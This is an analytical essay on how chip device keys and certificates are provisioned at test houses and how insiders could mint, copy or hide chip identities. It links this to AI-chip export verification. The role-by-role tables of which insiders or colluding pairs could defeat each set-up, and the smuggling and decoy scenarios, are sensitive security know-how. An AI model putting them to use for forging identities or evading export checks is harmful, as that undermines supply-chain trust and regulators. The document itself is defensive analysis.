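A chip with a serial number still needs a device key, and the designer needs an enrollment record containing the matching public key. This record normally leaves the chip through the tester, so the designer needs a way to tell whether the public key came from a real chip.

### Three ways to create a device key

A chip can generate its own key. A white paper by Intel employees, published by Digital Content Protection, describes how a random number generator on the chip produces a seed, which an algorithm expands into a key pair. The chip sends the tester the public key but never the device key. Nobody knows the public key before then, so the test house has to send it to the designer with the device identifier.

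A server can instead create the key and have the tester inject it into the chip. The white paper describes this as cost-effective and flexible for customers. This method also avoids relying on a new chip's random number generator. Sending the key unencrypted exposes it to the tester. The designer already knows the public key, so the enrollment record only needs to confirm which chip accepted which key.

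A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key from tiny differences between chips. In one common type, the chip reads a group of memory cells at power-up, before any software has written to them. Small variations in each cell's transistors tend to make it start at one particular value, 0 or 1, and the pattern of values differs from chip to chip. The white paper rates PUFs among the most effective options.

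A few cells start differently each time, but the key has to be exactly the same, so the chip stores correction data, usually called helper data. Suppose five cells normally start as 10110 and the chip needs to remember a secret bit, 1. It repeats the bit five times, giving 11111, and marks the positions where the cells differ from 11111, giving 01001. At a later start, one cell flips and the cells read 10010. The chip inverts the two marked positions, gets 11011 and takes the majority value, which is 1.

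Anyone who reads the helper data 01001 learns that the cells normally start as either 10110 or 01001, but not which, so the secret bit stays hidden. This holds only if the cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1. If they favour one value, the helper data leaks part of the key. Real chips use more efficient codes, and the correction must handle any changes caused by packaging, temperature and age.

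| Method | What the tester sees | What the designer must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Generated in the chip | The public key | Device identifier and public key |
| Injected from outside | The device key, or an encrypted copy | Device identifier and confirmation of which key the chip accepted |
| Derived from a PUF | The public key, and sometimes the helper data | Device identifier and public key, plus the helper data if the chip can't store it |

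A secret that never appears on the test floor can still leak elsewhere. *Onboarding software on secure devices to generate device identities* (Duval, 2021), a patent assigned to the memory maker Micron, describes a key server that keeps a copy of the secret the factory put into each chip. The owner can register the chip after it leaves the factory, but someone who broke into the server could copy every chip listed there.

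### OpenTitan's exchange, message by message

OpenTitan's provisioning specification puts a provisioning appliance with an attached HSM on the test floor. The appliance runs only signed software. A cloud service authenticates it, then sends it, encrypted, a list of device identifiers and the secrets it needs to sign certificates. If the wafer-sort site has already uploaded the identifiers it wrote, the appliance can refuse any that aren't on the list.

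When the chip generates its own secrets, the exchange works as follows:

1. The tester reads the device identifier through the chip's test port. If each chip has its own unlock tokens, the appliance returns the tokens for that identifier.
2. The tester unlocks the chip and loads the enrollment software. The chip checks the software's signature against a public key in its read-only memory.
3. The chip generates its secrets, stores them in fuses and flash memory, and locks them.
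4. The chip outputs a message containing a four-letter label, the message size, the device identifier and the public key, followed by a MAC over all of these. It keeps repeating the message so that the tester doesn't have to catch it at an exact moment.
5. The tester passes the message to the appliance, which recomputes the MAC. If the two MACs match, the appliance signs a certificate for the public key.
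6. The appliance returns the certificate with another MAC, and the tester feeds it to the chip in pieces of one kilobyte. The chip checks the MAC and stores the certificate.
7. The tester loads the factory software, and the chip derives its identity key again.
8. The appliance sends a copy of the certificate to the registry.

The tester can read these messages, but it can't alter them without the MAC key. If an altered test program replaces the chip's public key with one from a laptop, the MAC no longer matches and the appliance won't sign. Resending an old message only produces another certificate for the same chip and key. The certificate message has a different label, which stops anyone from sending the chip's own message back to it as a certificate.

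Step 7 can fail by accident if the tester loads the wrong version of the factory software. The identity key depends partly on a hash of that software, so the chip derives a different key that no longer matches its certificate. A final comparison of the chip's public key with its certificate reveals the mistake.

When the appliance creates the secrets, the chip first generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key with its identifier and a MAC. The appliance uses the temporary key to encrypt the device secrets and the certificate. The chip accepts them only if the sender's public key is on a list in the signed enrollment software. The tester therefore handles the secrets only in encrypted form, but the appliance knows all of them for at least a short time.

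### The assumption about the foundry

Both versions of OpenTitan's exchange depend on the MAC key, which the chip and the appliance compute with an authentication function whose details the public specification omits. A new chip has no enrolled key, so the function probably relies on a value built into the silicon. The foundry that makes the silicon might be able to extract that value, and the test house handles the messages it protects.

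OpenTitan therefore assumes that the foundry doesn't collude with the test house to attack the authentication function. The specification mentions its developers are considering mitigations but doesn't describe them.

If the assumption fails, someone at the test house who knew the MAC key could submit a public key generated on a laptop under a real device identifier, and the appliance would sign it. If the chip's secrets are injected, that person could submit a temporary key and receive the secrets in readable form. If the MAC key is the same on every chip, a single leak would affect the whole design until the designer changed the silicon.

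One employee with the right access at each company might be enough for collusion, even without an agreement between the companies. The two companies may also be less separate than the assumption implies, because a foundry that does its own packaging and some of the testing may have both the silicon data and the messages.

### Caliptra's certificate request

A Caliptra chip outputs a certificate signing request, a standard file that contains a public key and is signed with the matching private key. The signature shows that whoever made the request holds the private key. But a laptop can make an equally valid request for its own key, so the chip adds a message authentication code (MAC).

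In the procedure published by CHIPS Alliance, the tester collects the request and the MAC and forwards both to an HSM on an isolated manufacturing network. The HSM checks the MAC and signs the certificate. Each chip can have two certificates, one for a conventional elliptic-curve key and one for a key that uses ML-DSA, a newer type of signature designed to resist quantum computers. The signature on the elliptic-curve certificate takes 96 bytes, and the signature on the ML-DSA certificate takes 4,627.

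The chip stores only a certificate's details in its fuses and rebuilds the certificate when it starts up. Other memory or an outside service holds the long signatures. The fuses also include a 16-byte field for the manufacturing HSM's identifier, which could help a designer trace chips if something went wrong with that HSM.

The CHIPS Alliance guide doesn't explain where the MAC key comes from. Its fuse map has no field for a MAC key, and the tester writes the spare secret fields only in the production state, after the chip has made its request. This suggests that the MAC key is built into the circuits and is therefore the same on every chip of the design.

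If so, the people who could know the key include the designer's engineers who put it into the circuits, anyone at the foundry who can extract it from the manufacturing data, and whoever loads it into the HSM. A skilled attacker might also extract it from a finished chip. The test house doesn't need the key, provided the HSM never reveals it. Caliptra would then have much the same weakness as OpenTitan, so a designer should confirm where the key comes from and record who has handled it.

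### Intel's signed list of public keys

Intel's 2025 flow doesn't need a certificate-signing key on the test floor. In the Digital Content Protection white paper, the test house reads each die's public key at wafer sort, which Intel calls die sort. It puts the keys in a manifest with data such as each chip's unique identifier, and sends the signed manifest to a separate certificate facility through a secure file server or a cloud service.

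The facility creates a certificate request for each public key and sends it to a certificate authority. This can be an authority whose root key the facility keeps in HSMs with no outside network connection, or one the customer provides. The signed certificates then go back to the test house or to a board factory, which writes them into fuses or flash memory. A final step disables outside access to the certificate storage.

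The delay between wafer sort and final test helps security because, before signing, the facility can check a whole batch for repeated keys, unknown identifiers or more entries than dies. OpenTitan's appliance, by contrast, has to accept or reject each chip while it is in the tester.

The drawback is that the facility signs certificates for chips that later fail. In the invented lot from the previous section, 1,050 dies pass wafer sort but only 978 chips ship. If the facility endorses every die that passed, 72 valid certificates will belong to chips that were lost or scrapped, and some of those chips may still work. The designer needs to revoke these certificates after final test.

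A stolen list would do little harm because it contains only public keys. False entries are the greater danger, since each one can become a valid certificate. The signature on the list prevents later changes, but it doesn't show that the entries were true at signing.

It therefore matters who holds the key that signs the list. The white paper calls it a "pre-trusted" key without identifying its holder. If the key is on the test house's server, an administrator can add an entry and sign the list. If the key is in the designer's HSM at the test house, the HSM will still sign a false list that an altered test program submits. The designer would be better protected if each chip added a MAC to its own entry, as OpenTitan and Caliptra chips do. However, this brings back the problem of the shared MAC key.

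The white paper specifies PKCS#10, a standard format in which the request is normally signed with the private key. The certificate facility receives only public keys, so it can't produce that signature. Unless the chips also supply signatures, the facility has no evidence that anyone holds the matching private keys.

The designer could close part of this gap by challenging each chip at final test before releasing its certificate, but the challenge would pass through the tester, which could forward it to a laptop. A buyer can run a more convincing check on its own premises.

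### Endorsement before or after delivery

Trippel and colleagues set out three delivery scenarios for Caliptra, which differ mainly in who signs the certificate and when.

| Scenario | Who provisions the secret | Who endorses the chip | What the chip has on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner is also the vendor | Owner | Owner, during testing or later from a secure database | Whatever the owner chooses |
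| A vendor builds chips for one owner | Vendor | Owner, when the chips arrive | A secret but no endorsed certificate |
| A vendor sells on the open market | Vendor | Vendor, before shipment | A secret and an endorsed certificate |

A cloud company that designs its own accelerators would fit the first scenario. It runs the whole system, including the HSM, and can choose to sign at the test house or later.

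When a vendor builds chips for one owner, the tester collects the certificate requests and the vendor sends them to the owner separately from the chips. The owner can then match each delivered chip to a request, challenge the chip to prove it holds the matching private key, and sign its certificate. A false entry gets no certificate unless a delivered chip can pass the challenge for it, and the owner investigates any chip that has no request. This seems the best of the three arrangements for catching false entries.

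A disadvantage is that anyone else who relies on the certificates must trust the owner not to endorse keys held by ordinary computers. For a regulator, that owner may be the company it wants to check.

Open-market chips need certificates that any buyer can verify immediately. The vendor has to sign each certificate before it knows whether the chip will reach a customer, so the evidence from the test house matters most for these chips. Most of Nvidia's accelerators are presumably in this group.

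### Commercial provisioning services

Many chip companies lack the expertise to run HSMs and certificate authorities. The *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023), which describes a commercial service, notes that component makers must build this complex infrastructure or outsource it.

Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, offers a programme in which a company buying security chips sets up its own root certificate authority and signs a subordinate authority for the chip vendor's or distributor's factory. The chips arrive with certificates that lead back to the buyer's root. Keyfactor says this helps limit counterfeiting by contract manufacturers. In another Keyfactor design, a registration authority supplied by Trusted Objects handles certificate requests for a programming machine on the factory floor.

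Certicom advertises a service that tracks serial numbers and identity data from the wafer to the finished board. Intel's own IT department has built secure infrastructure for outsourced assembly and test sites.

An outside service may have better equipment and more experienced staff, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. The service may hold an authority that can endorse chips, so the designer has to ask who can use that authority and what evidence the service requires before signing. The service also gets its data from the tester.

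In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas, chief executive of Archon Design Solutions, proposes that every company in the supply chain sign a certificate at each hand-off, from wafer to die, package and board. Each certificate would refer to the earlier ones. The designer would specify the format, and the chain of certificates would begin under the designer's authority rather than with the factory's own numbers. This would make it easier to find the site where a false record entered the chain, but a dishonest site could still sign one.

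### What Nvidia has published

Nvidia has disclosed much more about how its GPUs prove their identities than about how they get them. The most detailed independent account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). They intercepted the certificates and attestation reports of an H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator, and compared their observations with Nvidia's patents and other documents.

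Each H100 has a unique device key in its fuses, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. When the GPU starts, it combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Five certificates connect those reports to Nvidia:

1. The root certificate, which the verifier takes from its own trusted copy.
2. A model certificate.
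3. A provisioner certificate, whose key signs the certificates of individual GPUs.
4. The device identity certificate for one GPU.
5. The attestation certificate, which the GPU's device key signs.

The driver supplies the upper three certificates, and the GPU supplies the other two.

*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a slide deck, adds that the driver builds the device certificate from a public key in the GPU's EEPROM, a rewritable memory outside the fuses. Nvidia could therefore add the certificate data after the chip leaves the test house, for example during board assembly, but the slides don't specify when this happens. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that the newer Blackwell GPUs also use a fused key.

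Nvidia gives more detail about a different product, the switch tray, which holds the switches that connect GPUs in a rack. Each tray contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a root authority and an intermediate authority kept at Nvidia's headquarters. Provisioning authorities for the manufacturing facilities sit below them and directly certify the key that signs each TPM's reports.

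Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four such lower-level authorities for its VR NVL switch trays, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, but doesn't name the sites. The gaps in the numbering may mean that other authorities exist, that Nvidia has retired some, or only that it doesn't number them consecutively.

A TPM is easier to enroll safely than a new GPU because it arrives with an endorsement key that its manufacturer has already certified. This key can only decrypt. Nvidia can check that a new key belongs to a genuine TPM by encrypting a random value so that only that TPM can recover it. A GPU die normally has no certified key when it arrives at wafer sort.

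The GPU's provisioner certificate occupies roughly the same position as a facility's authority in the TPM chain. This similarity suggests that Nvidia might also have a provisioner certificate for each site that enrolls GPUs, but the study by Gu and colleagues doesn't establish this. The driver has to include the provisioner certificate, so adding an authority for each plant might require driver updates, which is a reason to have only a few.

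Practices also vary among Nvidia's other products. On its BlueField-3 network processors, the upper three certificates come with the software image, and the factory writes the fourth into protected memory during production, according to Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. Customers can add their own certificate chains. Nvidia's external roots of trust, which are separate controllers, don't allow this and support only certificates under an Nvidia root, according to Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

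The white paper, the slides and the study don't identify the company or site that loads the H100's device key, or explain whether the GPU generates the key or receives it. Gu and colleagues write that the key is fused during silicon manufacturing, which could mean wafer sort, final test or another stage. It is also unclear where the provisioner's signing key is kept. Nvidia may disclose more in the certificate policies on its Nvidia Device Identity Services site or in private documents for customers.

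Outsiders could answer one of these questions themselves by comparing the issuers named in the device certificates of enough GPUs. They could find out how many provisioners there are, and perhaps use package markings to link them to sites.

### Network outages and late records

A test house's connection to the designer can fail. OpenTitan's specification requires the provisioning appliance to cope with unstable connections and store messages until it can send them. The appliance can sign certificates locally, so the testers can continue during an outage.

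Storage space is unlikely to be a problem. Suppose ten testers each enroll 60 chips an hour and the connection fails for eight hours. The appliance would have to store 4,800 records. Even with the long ML-DSA signatures, a record might take about 10 kilobytes, so the backlog would be around 48 megabytes.

Losing the backlog would be much worse. If the appliance's disk failed, 4,800 chips could have valid certificates but no registry entries. A verifier who checked only the certificate would accept them, while one who also checked the registry would reject them. An insider could also blame an outage for deliberately deleted records.

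The appliance should therefore keep a second copy on another machine, and the test house should hold the chips until the designer confirms that their records have arrived. Numbering the records would let the designer detect a missing one even if the test house didn't report it. OpenTitan already requires manufacturers to put an ever-increasing counter into the encrypted messages that carry injected secrets. Enrollment records could use a similar counter, kept inside the HSM.

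The designer can also limit how many certificates the appliance may sign without contacting the designer. In the invented lot, 1,029 packaged chips enter final test, so the HSM could stop after 1,029 different public keys. Retests that reuse a key wouldn't count again. Chips that generate a new key on each run would need a small allowance above that limit, and the designer should ask for the identifiers of the chips that used it.

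If the signing key is kept somewhere else, an outage delays the certificates instead. The tester can store the requests and continue, but Intel's flow writes the certificates into the chip, so missing ones could hold up the fusing stage. An outside service can hold a Caliptra chip's signatures, so the designer can add them after the chip has shipped.

Late endorsement also lets the designer wait for the shipping list, reconcile the records with it, and sign only for the chips on it, so a chip that disappeared during testing never gets a certificate. This seems better than signing on the test floor if the designer's customers can tolerate the delay.

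The designer should give late records some scrutiny. It should store both the time the tester created each record and the time its own server received it, because the test house controls the tester's clock. A record that arrives a day after a known outage is unremarkable, but if one arrives three months later, for a chip from a lot that has already been reconciled, the designer should get an explanation and preferably check the chip itself.

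### The registry and the loss of a signing key

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes an alternative in which each chip signs its own certificate and the verifier looks up the chip's public key in a trustworthy registry. The test house then has no certificate-signing key for anyone to steal. But every verifier needs access to the registry, and anyone who can add an entry can create a valid identity.

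Most designs use both certificates and a registry. In OpenTitan's flow, buyers can import device identifiers and certificates from the designer's registry into their own. The designer can also publish lists of revoked certificates in its registry, which distributes them to the chips' owners.

Nvidia runs a live certificate status service. According to its *API Documentation*, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for a certificate, and the sample response is valid for one day. An H100 verifier checks the status of each certificate in the chain, so Nvidia could reject every GPU under one provisioner by revoking that provisioner's certificate.

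The main advantage of giving each plant its own authority is that if someone steals one plant's signing key, the designer can revoke that plant's authority without affecting chips from the others. If all plants shared a single authority, the same theft would put every chip in doubt.

Even so, revoking one facility's authority can do a lot of damage. Suppose a plant has endorsed 200,000 accelerators over two years and someone steals its signing key in the last month. Revocation would stop the thief from creating usable certificates, but all 200,000 genuine chips would fail their checks.

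The designer can revoke the old authority and use a new one to issue certificates for the public keys it received before the theft. It can identify those keys from the registry, because its own server recorded when each certificate arrived. The dates on the certificates aren't enough, because the thief can put any date on a new certificate. This approach requires a reliable estimate of when the theft happened and a registry that the thief couldn't alter.

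The new certificates then have to reach the chips or their verifiers. This is fairly easy if the certificates are in rewritable memory or an outside service. It is much harder if the factory has written them into fuses, and verifiers might then have to fetch the replacements from the registry. New certificates also don't help if the thief has copied the device keys. A single break-in at an appliance that injects keys may expose both the signing key and the device keys, whereas chips that generate their own keys would need only new certificates.

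Designers can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing each facility's authority regularly. With a new one every quarter, the plant in the example would have used eight authorities, each covering about 25,000 chips. If the designer had destroyed the older keys, theft of the current key would affect an eighth as many chips. But the designer would have to distribute more certificates and track more authorities.

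There is little shared guidance on revoking certificates after the key that signed them is stolen. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, is drafting a specification for endorsing device identities, but the draft excludes certificate revocation. Revocation also works only if verifiers receive the revocation lists. A data centre without an outside connection has to import the lists by hand, and until it does, its verifiers will keep accepting certificates signed with the stolen key.

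## Where an insider could mint or copy an identity

Stealing a certificate-signing key is one route to a false identity, but few people at a test house can reach such a key. The other routes use access that people need for ordinary work, such as editing a test program or carrying a tray of rejects to the scrap store.

Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a secure processor before it goes into service. Several companies can take part even in giving the chip its first identity. OpenTitan lists a designer, a foundry, a test house and a separate provisioning company among those that may share this work. Six roles cover most of the access that matters:

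- Tester administrators run the computers that control the testers.
- Product engineers edit test programs and take chips away as samples.
- Key administrators run the key server, or the provisioning appliance and its HSM.
- Operators and warehouse staff handle the chips.
- Foundry engineers can read the manufacturing data, including any secret built into the silicon.
- Signing staff at the designer approve certificates, firmware and changes to the registry.

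### Minting an identity

An insider who wants to mint an identity must either use the endorsement key or submit a record that the signer will accept. Key administrators can often use the endorsement key through the HSM, but the HSM's log would then contain more signatures than there were chips. A key administrator may be able to delete a local log, so the designer should receive a copy of each entry as soon as the HSM signs.

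Anyone who controls the connection between the chip and the signer can try to submit a false record. The Open Compute Project's Caliptra specification warns that, with version 1.0 alone, an attacker in the supply chain could pose as a chip by sending the signer their own certificate request. Version 2.0 protects the requests with a MAC, and CHIPS Alliance's *hardware spec* lists the MAC key among that version's changes. A tester administrator then also needs that key to replace a request.

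A false record has to include a device identifier, and the choice of identifier determines which other record contradicts it.

| Identifier in the false record | What contradicts it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A chip that went to scrap | The scrap list | The designer, by comparing the list with the registry |
| A chip that has already enrolled | The chip's own enrollment record | The designer, by searching for duplicates |
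| A shipped chip, with a false key in place of its own | The chip's reply to a challenge | The buyer, on first use |
| A die that never existed | The foundry's wafer count | The designer, if the foundry reports to it directly |

Replacing a shipped chip's key is the hardest of these to find in the records, because the registry still has one entry for the chip and every total balances. A laptop holding the replacement key can pass as the chip, while the real chip can't prove its identity because nobody endorsed its key. An honest buyer would complain that the new accelerator fails its first check, but a buyer working with the insider would say nothing.

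### One leaked secret in a run of 100,000 chips

The damage from a leaked MAC key depends on how many chips share it. Suppose a designer sends 100,000 packaged chips to final test in lots of 1,029, like the one in the earlier example. Each lot has about 41 chips from each wafer.

| Chips that share the secret | Identities at risk from one leak | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole product line | 100,000, plus any later runs | 100% |
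| One lot | 1,029 | 1% |
| One wafer | About 41 | 0.04% |
| None | 1 | 0.001% |

These are upper limits. A leaked MAC key doesn't reveal any device keys, so it can't be used to copy chips that have already enrolled. If the key leaked halfway through the run, the designer could still trust the first 50,000 records, but only if the designer knew when the leak happened.

A careful insider would avoid duplicates by using the identifiers of rejected chips. At the earlier example's 5 percent reject rate, the run has about 5,000 rejects at final test. Minting an identity from each would give the registry about 5,000 more entries than the shipping list, and a designer who compared the two would notice immediately.

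Giving each chip its own secret limits the damage from one leak, but not necessarily from one dishonest person. If a tester handles 60 chips an hour around the clock, an administrator who records every secret passing through it will have 10,080 after a week, a tenth of the run. Recording is hard to prevent because a blank die has no key to decrypt a message with. The temporary key pair described earlier would defeat simple recording, but an altered test program could substitute a different public key.

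OpenTitan's *Provisioning System*, last edited in June 2025, describes a flow with this problem. At wafer sort, the tester requests a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret" from the provisioning appliance and passes it to the die. At final test, the chip signs its certificate data with a key derived from that secret, and the appliance checks the signature before endorsing the chip. The name suggests that all dies on a wafer may share the secret, but the description doesn't confirm this.

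This seems better than a single MAC key built into the silicon. A leak would affect far fewer chips, and foundry engineers couldn't find the secret in the manufacturing data. But the secret passes through the wafer-sort tester, and OpenTitan doesn't mention encrypting it on the way. An administrator who recorded it at wafer sort might be able to use it at final test, or pass it to a colleague there.

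### Copying an identity

To copy an identity, an insider needs the device key or enough information to compute it. If a server sends device keys unencrypted, tester administrators and product engineers can record them. Key administrators can take them from the server, and anyone who can read its backups can take them from there. Anyone who knows a placeholder secret left over from debugging can copy the chip's identity without recording anything.

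Caliptra offers some protection even when the seed comes from outside the chip. The fuses hold the seed in scrambled form, and the chip unscrambles it at start-up with a key built into the circuits. An insider who records the scrambled seed therefore can't compute the device key from it alone.

The Open Compute Project advises chip vendors to consider two remaining threats from the systems that inject seeds. An insider there might be able to use the unscrambling key, or might write the same seed into several chips. The insider can repeat a seed without knowing any secret, because two chips of the same design will derive the same device key from it. If both chips enroll, the registry will contain a repeated public key. If one enrolls and the other is stolen without being recorded, the registry will look normal, and the stolen chip can pass as the enrolled one.

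Copying an identity is much harder if the chip generates its own key. An insider would have to find a debug function that was still open, weaken the random number generator, or persuade signing staff at the designer to approve firmware that reveals the key. If the chip works as intended, controlling the tester isn't enough to do any of these.

Where copying is possible, it leaves very little evidence at the test house because the enrollment record remains true. A key server's log might show that it issued more keys than there were chips, or issued one key twice, but it wouldn't show that a tester administrator had saved each key as it passed. The first contradiction may then come years later, if the same identity replies from two places, and it would be visible to the company or agency that runs the checks, not to the test house. Nobody will see a contradiction if the owner keeps the real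 chip offline.

### Taking a chip without a record

To take an unrecorded chip, someone needs physical custody of it and a false log entry to explain its absence. Operators and warehouse staff have custody, and tester administrators can falsify the log. Product engineers may be able to do both, since they take samples and can edit the binning rules. The theft requires no secrets, so it works however the device keys are created.

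As in the earlier lot, some of the scrap will be missing. Whoever counts the scrap is best placed to notice, and that person normally works for the test house or its scrap contractor.

A chip that enrolls before the insider marks it as a reject leaves with a valid certificate, but the designer can find its identifier on the scrap list and revoke the certificate. With late endorsement, the chip would never get a certificate.

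### What each role can do alone

The following table compares three set-ups: key injection in the clear, key injection through an HSM, and key generation on the chip. With injection in the clear, the tester handles unencrypted device keys and the enrollment record has no MAC. With injection through an HSM, the HSM encrypts each device key for the chip, and a single key administrator can operate it. In both the HSM and on-chip set-ups, a MAC key built into the silicon protects the chip's messages, and the chip's debug functions are closed.

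| Role | Injection in the clear | Injection through an HSM | Generation on the chip | Unrecorded chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester administrator | Mint and copy | Neither | Neither | Can falsify the log but lacks custody |
| Product engineer | Mint and copy | Neither | Neither | Yes, if the job includes taking samples |
| Key administrator | Mint and copy | Mint | Mint | No |
| Operator or warehouse worker | Neither | Neither | Neither | Has custody but can't explain the loss |
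| Foundry engineer | Neither | Neither | Neither | No |
| Signing staff at the designer | Mint | Mint | Mint | No |

Ending injection in the clear brings the biggest improvement, because tester administrators and product engineers can then no longer mint or copy an identity on their own. They usually outnumber key administrators and may work night shifts with little supervision. Replacing HSM injection with generation on the chip changes nothing in the table, because its advantage is protection against copying by people who work together.

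### Pairs that can defeat each set-up

| Set-up | People who must cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in the clear | No pair needed | One person can mint and copy |
| Injection through an HSM | Tester administrator and foundry engineer | Mint |
| Injection through an HSM | Key administrator and the person who signs the appliance's software | Copy |
| Generation on the chip | Tester administrator and foundry engineer | Mint |
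| Generation on the chip | Tester administrator and the person who signs the chip's firmware | Copy |
| Any | Operator and tester administrator | Unrecorded chip |

Altered appliance software could save every device key the appliance creates, and the chips would still behave normally. If the chips generate their own keys instead, insiders have to get false firmware onto each chip, and the designer can look for it afterwards by checking which firmware its staff have signed.

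OpenTitan assumes that the tester administrator and the foundry engineer won't collude. But if an attacker extracted a shared MAC key from a finished chip, a single tester administrator could then mint identities for the rest of the product line without the foundry engineer.

With the wafer authentication secret, the pair would be an administrator at wafer sort and another at final test. If one test house runs both stages on the same network, they may be the same person. A designer using this arrangement would be safer with different companies at the two stages, or at least separate administrators.

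Requiring two key administrators to approve each use of the HSM would stop either from minting an identity alone. This should be practical for rare tasks, such as changing the HSM's configuration, but two people can't approve every certificate on a busy line. The HSM therefore needs rules for routine signing that no single administrator can change.

Counting how many insiders would have to collude is less useful if the adversary is a government. A state could order a test house to cooperate, which would give it the help of staff in every role at that site, and could put pressure on a foundry in the same country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips to verify their own compliance, and says that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

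### The value of a false identity

A false chip identity is valuable only if someone relies on real ones, and American legislators are considering rules that could make chip identities much more important. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow checks by facility inspection, company attestation or location signals from the chip. It was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a set of chip measures.

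The leading technical proposal for verifying a chip's location combines timed replies with a central register. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for it in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a server checks that the reply was signed with a private key unique to the chip.

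Without authentication, the replies prove very little. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains that a private data centre could imitate the outside servers and make a chip appear to be near them. Best considers authenticated connections a solution, but they help only as long as nobody else has the keys.

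| False identity | Against a registry | Against a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Minted | Adds an accelerator that doesn't exist | Replies from any place the holder chooses, but under its own entry |
| Minted in place of a real chip's key | The number of entries stays correct | Replies for the real chip, which can be elsewhere |
| Copied | The number of entries stays correct | Replies for the real chip, which can be elsewhere |
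| Unrecorded chip | Leaves out a working accelerator | Nobody knows to check it |

An identity minted under a scrapped chip's number is of limited use to a smuggler. If the registry shows that a company bought chips 1 to 1,000, a laptop that answers as chip 5,000 doesn't help the company account for any that are missing. It would help if the regulator counted valid replies without checking the chip numbers. The laptop could also sign false attestation reports, for instance to convince a customer that confidential data was going to a protected accelerator, or an inspector that a chip was running only permitted software.

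A copied identity is more useful to a smuggler than a newly minted one because it lets the smuggler leave a decoy at the approved site. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes this as the attack that chip authentication has to prevent.

A smuggler without the key would have to relay each challenge to the real chip, which adds delay. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate that each kilometre of optical fibre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. In their simulations of an ordinary 5G connection, the verifier had to allow 39.28 milliseconds more than the fastest honest reply, enough by their formula to hide a relay of about 3,900 kilometres. Their low-latency design reduced this allowance to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 260 kilometres.

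More precise timing doesn't help against a copied key, because a decoy using the key at the approved site would show no extra distance. Rajaraman and colleagues' design adds another obstacle by linking the chip's identity to a mobile subscription and putting the radio inside the chip's package. The smuggler would also need to copy the subscription's credentials. If the same factory loaded the key and the credentials, one insider might be able to supply both.

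Physical checks are better at exposing decoys. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro took part in a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with false labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald cite the case in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) and suggest that inspectors confirm serial numbers by powering on a chip and having it prove its identity. A replica containing a small computer and a copied device key could pass that test, so inspectors should also check that the machine can perform an accelerator's calculations at full speed.

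Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the American export-control agency pick chips at random and require their owners to deliver them to a nearby embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. If decoys had replaced 5 percent of a company's chips, sixty random requests would have about a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one decoy. At 1 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. Requests can't find an unrecorded chip, because its serial number isn't on the list the agency picks from.

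### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying accelerators by small manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

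This would remove the device key, but someone would still have to run the program on every chip before sale and record the results. System-level test would be a natural time to do it, and an insider there could register results from the wrong machine. The verifier would also need a secret store of challenges and expected fingerprints, and anyone who copied it could build a decoy that looked up the answers.

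Variation in run time is another difficulty. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 percent variation would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that inconsistent run times would help someone move a chip, and that their method needs larger trials and more security testing.

### Are smuggling and key extraction easier?

A smuggler currently has little reason to bribe anyone at a test house. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. If each cost $30,000, that would be about 33,000 GPUs. In October 2026, prosecutors accused the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, of using false end-user paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators used shipping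 and payment records to reconstruct the cases that Rajaraman and colleagues describe. The chips did not transmit any reports, so there were no identity checks to defeat.

Even if checks become compulsory, a smuggler could buy a chip and try to extract its device key. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia's protections aren't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they cite research on extracting secrets with focused ion beams and laser microscopes. The smuggler can work in private for as long as necessary, with no test house employee there to report the attempt.

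Both objections are good reasons not to treat the test house as the main weakness today. But extraction is slow if the attacker has to repeat it on every chip. If a laboratory needed two days per chip, extracting 10,000 keys would take about 55 years. An insider who recorded injected keys on one busy tester could collect that many in a week, with almost no extra work for each additional key. A software flaw that exposed device keys remotely could yield just as many, but the designer might be able to fix it with an update.

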